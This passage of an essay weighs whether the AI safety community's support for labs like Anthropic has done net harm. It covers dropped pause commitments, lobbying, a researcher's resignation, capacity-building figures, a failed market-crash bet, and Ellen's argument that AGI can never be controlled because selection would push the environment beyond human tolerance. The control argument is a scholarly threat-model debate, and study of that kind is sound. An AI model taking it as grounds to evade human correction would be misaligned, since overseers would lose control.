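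The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, believing that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that safety-minded staff will hold a company to its promises, because one such employee argued, on safety grounds, for dropping a promise. The employee may have been right about the requirements, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that obliges Anthropic to stop. Anthropic dropped that rule partly because of competition, which Ellen had said would weaken the companies' good intentions.

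On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay. He also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

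The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but neither measure gives researchers much time for a problem they don't yet know how to solve.

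Samin had also complained that Anthropic promised in 2023 to "sound the alarm" if alignment looked very hard, but never said what evidence would make it do so. Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint. In June 2026 it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, as described in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress that September, though he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

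#### Lobbying

Ellen and Samin both accuse Anthropic of pushing for weak laws. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce the plans before any harm occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

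In his November 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to give up this kind of enforcement before harm occurs. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, but his view on this point is now closer to that of Anthropic's 2024 critics than to the company's position at the time.

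The scaling policies may have done more for regulation than the lobbying. According to GovAI, these kinds of policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The people who wrote them can fairly claim some credit, even though Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

#### The trust and the military

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. Samin suspected that the trust was weak and that its directors might not be able to dismiss the chief executive. Later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing the trust regularly. These changes help the trust learn what the company is doing, but they don't settle whether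 its directors could dismiss the chief executive.

Ellen also objected to Anthropic's military work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The following February it refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic had sought the military's business, but it gave up a large customer on principle.

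This record fits neither Samin's picture of a company that behaves like any other nor Amodei's claim that it validates the whole strategy. It is also poor evidence about safety staff, because Amodei and his co-founders made most of these decisions and outsiders cannot tell how much employees influenced them.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Some employees have publicly tried to influence the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

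Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so his work was on capabilities, not safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received his first shares.

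The commenter who defended capabilities jobs in 2024 had predicted that people would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a safety researcher. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which fits that prediction. They only partly meet Ellen's test, because Coxon gave his opinion of the companies but no documents or examples of specific malpractice that a lawyer could use. He had also spent three years helping to build what he feared before he warned anyone, which also counts against taking a capabilities job.

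Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more worried.

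Carlsmith had named Hubinger among the people doing good at Anthropic whether or not the company does. Hubinger's reply shows that a senior safety researcher can publicly contradict his employer's hopeful tone and keep his job, at least for now. The reply is much less encouraging about the research. Hubinger's team may well have done good, since nobody knows how much worse Claude would be without it. But five years after Anthropic's founders set out to put safety first, the company's head of alignment science could not point to a plan for the problem that Ellen thinks has no solution.

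## How to weigh the community as a whole

Like Ellen, Oliver Habryka helped build the AI safety community and came to doubt it. He had rebuilt LessWrong, and in March 2023 he closed an office in Berkeley that his organisation, Lightcone, had opened for the community 19 months earlier. About 500 to 600 people had used it, and the rent alone was $70,000 a month. Habryka now thought growing the community was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify the effort.

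Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that the community and its ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive much sooner because of them. He would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought that talk of AGI's dangers had mostly made people more eager to build it, and he worried that much of his own work had been bad for the world. But he suspected that he was also motivated by feeling alienated from his social circle, which had become more professional.

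Outsiders could agree that the community had been influential and be pleased about it. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quoted Habryka's statement, called the influence "truly remarkable" and congratulated the people responsible.

Habryka gave no figure. In the discussion below his statement, one commenter, who was very angry about the speed-up, guessed that the community had brought AGI forward by about five years. Another put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at 3%. A third was not sure that five more years before AGI would be worth giving up the whole history of LessWrong, including its early work on describing the alignment problem. These guesses are no better supported than the 6 months to 3 years that a defender of the OpenAI grant attributed to OpenAI's staff.

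### If the companies count, so do the warnings

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds efforts to recruit, train and connect people to work on AI risk, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A member of the team defended this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). The basic argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk achieves nearly twice as much as they could have alone. In the team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named something the team funded among the top four influences on their careers. The grantmaker admitted that the sample was haphazard and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its programmes in mind.

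Even taken at face value, the survey shows that these programmes change people's careers, but not whether those changes do good. The grantmaker's success stories include Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Under Ellen's argument about safety jobs, hires like these would be harmful.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that the founding of the companies was, loosely speaking, a result of capacity-building. The commenter was not sure whether it should count, but wrote that if it did, capacity-building had probably been "strongly net negative to date".

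Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits as broadly. The community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people turn to it when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration. Another participant agreed, and expected that a world without the community would have faced the same dangers "more blindly".

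Habryka is right that the community's warnings have to be counted along with its support for the companies. Ellen lists the support in detail but never puts a value on the warnings, which is a serious gap in the argument. Their value also depends on whether others would have given them anyway. Someone who thinks another company would have built GPT-3 can't assume that nobody else would have raised the alarm. Still, the community probably deserves a larger share of the credit for the warnings than of the blame for GPT, because companies had a financial incentive to build language models and hardly anyone had one to warn about them.

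Habryka did not think the community's overall effect was the most useful thing to argue about. He believed that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. His rough test, which he warned did not capture his whole judgement, is where a programme sends people. A programme does badly if it mostly sends them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, and well if their main incentive afterwards is to help others understand what is going on and to get it right. By this test, an organisation that explains AI risk to the public does well and a job board that sends engineers to OpenAI does badly. Safety jobs at AI companies are harder to classify, because the work may be honest while the employer still rewards progress on capabilities.

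Another commenter asked how many trainees end up doing capabilities work. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. A commenter from MATS, a research training programme, reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. They thought a programme might do as much good as harm if it produced just one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers.

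Those figures are reassuring only if the safety research works. The ratio in the example improves even if the 500 new safety researchers achieve nothing, while the 500 new capabilities researchers still bring AGI closer. One participant made the related objection that methods which align today's models but fail on much stronger ones may mainly help companies build the stronger ones.

### Whether past acceleration predicts more of it

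The community's past effect could differ from the effect of one more person joining it now. In another LessWrong exchange in 2026, a commenter argued that the community had sped AI up because so few other people took AGI seriously. By this account, it did a small share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work aimed at AGI, and so it helped create the AI companies. Now that AGI is "in the water supply", the commenter expected one more recruit to make much less difference.

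Someone else replied that most researchers who talk about AGI today do so because it has become respectable. People who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like are still rare, and they speed up AI development by showing everyone else what to build next. The example was Anthropic, whose staff took seriously the idea that AI might improve itself and caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind.

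Another commenter thought the scale of AI investment settled the matter. Ellen had said that investors put more than $600 billion a year into AI, and the commenter estimated safety spending at less than $0.2 billion. The commenter argued that it is far easier to double safety spending than to noticeably reduce AI investment, so anyone working on alignment "should sleep peacefully at night". The safety estimate looks low, given what one team at Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025, but even ten times that figure would be only about a third of 1% of AI investment.

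This argument is strong for a typical grant or recruit today but much weaker for the years before ChatGPT, when far less money went into large language models and $30 million mattered more to a company like OpenAI. It is also based on money, whereas the best evidence for acceleration concerns a few researchers who did unusually influential work. Most new recruits will probably speed AI up very little, but the community could still produce another group like Anthropic's founders.

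### Ellen's claim that nobody can control AGI

Ellen's belief that AGI can never be made safe comes largely from Forrest Landry, whom he calls his mentor. Ellen set out the argument in a post of June 2023. He uses "AGI" there for something more demanding than AI that can do most intellectual work. He means machinery that keeps learning and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people, which would include running the mines and the chip factories. The argument has four steps:

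1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones. Its hardware and software change as it does so.
2. Every part affects its surroundings in ways that nobody planned. Some of these effects happen to help parts of that kind to last or multiply, so those parts become more common. This is natural selection acting on machines.
3. Machines and their factories need different conditions from people. As selection favours whatever helps the machines, it gradually pushes the environment outside the narrow range in which people can live.
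4. To prevent this, the AGI would have to detect the harmful effects and correct them. But it can model only a tiny fraction of its effects on the world, and adding computing power to track more of them adds more parts, with effects of their own.

Ellen concludes that AGI would eventually kill everyone, whatever goals its makers gave it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

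The main objection is that a powerful, aligned AI would foresee the problem. A commenter who works on alignment argued that such an AI would deliberately choose the conditions on Earth rather than leave them to selection. It could also design successors with so much error correction that their copies would practically never drift. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability he disputes. He said error correction can keep stored data intact but can't detect all the effects a machine's hardware has on the outside world.

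Ellen is right that calling an AI superintelligent doesn't prove it could track all its effects. But his last step has a gap, because an AGI would not need to track them all if it could catch the ones that were building up to something lethal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules, because it only has to correct the temperature. Ellen accepts that the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but his post contained no formal reasoning to settle it. He later said that Anders Sandberg and two mathematicians were formalising a simplified model of the argument at AI Safety Camp. Unless someone shows that some lethal effects must escape correction, his claim is a conjecture, and not strong enough to decide how to judge a whole community.

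It has nevertheless affected support for the camp. A grant evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety projects, recommended against funding the 2023 camp. The evaluator found few of its research directions promising and was not very interested in its work on stopping uncontrollable AI. In the 2024 discussion of the camp's future, a critic said that Ellen's arguments about control made no sense and that several people had hesitated to take part because of him.

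Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen, replied that he had not accepted any projects she would have rejected, and that the research leads ran the projects with very little help from the organisers. She thought alignment was probably possible but would need more time, so she was happy to include projects that aimed to slow AI down. A former participant who had a low opinion of Ellen's technical posts still gave the camp €5,000, because he had found his own edition so useful. Judging the camp separately from Ellen's posts seems sensible, since most of its projects don't depend on Landry's argument.

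### An illustrative sum

How much the claim matters depends on how the risk the community has added compares with the risk it has removed. The added risk is the number of years by which the community brought AGI forward, multiplied by the extra risk of catastrophe from each lost year. The table uses invented numbers, in which each lost year adds 1 percentage point of risk, technical safety work removes 1 point if control is possible, and public warnings remove 1 point by leading to restrictions on AI.

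| Illustrative case | Risk added | Risk removed | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control possible, AGI 6 months sooner | 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 points lower |
| Control possible, AGI 3 years sooner | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 point higher |
| Control impossible, AGI 6 months sooner | 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 points lower |
| Control impossible, AGI 3 years sooner | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 points higher |

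Even if control is impossible and technical safety work removes no risk, warning the public can still reduce it, because people who believe the warning may stop companies from building AGI at all. Ellen's claim therefore makes the total worse, but it does not by itself make the community net-negative. In this example, whether the community has done more harm than good depends on the length of the acceleration. With other numbers, it could depend on Ellen's claim. If warnings removed only 0.3 points, accepting the claim would change the six-month result from 0.8 points less risk to 0.2 points more.

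The claim would also change some of the numbers that the table keeps fixed. If AGI is certain to kill everyone, acceleration is worse because it leaves less time to ban AGI, but a warning that leads to a ban is also worth far more. If the disaster could take centuries, technical work might still get people safely through the first decades.

Serious attempts to judge the community's total effect tend to come out close to even. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) includes acceleration, bad regulation, a false sense of security and hostile relations with future AI systems. It tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60%. It also quotes Karnofsky, who thinks people's confidence that they are doing good should fall closer to 50% as they learn about more such considerations, but that the work is still worth doing.

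### What Ellen would do instead

Ellen wants the community to withdraw its support from AI companies and join the people who already oppose them. He argued in September 2023 that many other communities wanted to stop big technology companies from scaling unsafe AI. His possible allies include artists whose work the companies train on and workers who could lose their jobs. In 2025 he also publicised opposition to AI among American conservatives.

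There is a good case for such alliances. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that protests about future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people, while far more are worried about jobs and cyberattacks. It cited an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on net, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But allies may want different things. A union might settle for job guarantees, and an artist for royalties, while AI companies keep scaling.

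The lawsuits have the same problem, because damages could make training more expensive, but a company that can afford them can carry on. Ellen wrote about fifteen cases against OpenAI in March 2024, and a year later he posted a map of 40 American copyright suits against AI companies. His idea for regulation is more direct. In the discussion under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he suggested that developers should have to get approval before selling a model, design it for specified uses, and have independent auditors check the safety tests.

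He also supports protest. In October 2024 he posted an explanation of why the protest group Stop AI was barricading OpenAI, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum voted it down to −13. In September 2025 he publicised hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind. The risks of protest also count when weighing the community's effects. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes the worry that activism could turn people against the cause, and a commenter there feared that some people would turn to violence to prevent an AI disaster. In December 2025 Ellen posted a journalist's inquiry into an organiser breaking a commitment to nonviolence.

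### The bet on a crash

In October 2024 Ellen called an AI market crash "our best bet for restricting AI". He expected AI companies to lose political influence as funding dried up and the press turned against them, so that campaigners could win enforceable restrictions. That August he had estimated at least an 80% chance of a large fall in AI investment and share prices within five years.

He offered to bet on it in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (2025). Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, took him up on it at shorter odds, and they published the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025). Abramovitch would pay Ellen $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and Ellen would pay Abramovitch $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant that at least two of these things happened:

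- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities against the weakened companies. The bet was worth taking only if his chance of winning was better than one in six. He first estimated it at about one in four. Within two weeks he had cut his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he still honoured the bet.

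Ellen has lost his bet that the AI market would crash. Lee Bousfield pointed out in early 2026 that a crash under the bet's terms was already impossible, because OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and both companies had presumably passed their 2026 thresholds by the end of February. Abramovitch agreed in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* and said he had asked Ellen for payment.

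The terms were a compromise and did not match Ellen's forecast very well. He thought investment was likely to collapse by 2029 while customers mostly kept paying, and that could still happen. But his plan depends on a crash that leaves the companies politically weak, and their revenue has grown much faster than he expected. A crash would also leave their data centres intact. Whoever bought the chips cheaply afterwards could train new models on them, unless campaigners had won the restrictions they want by then.
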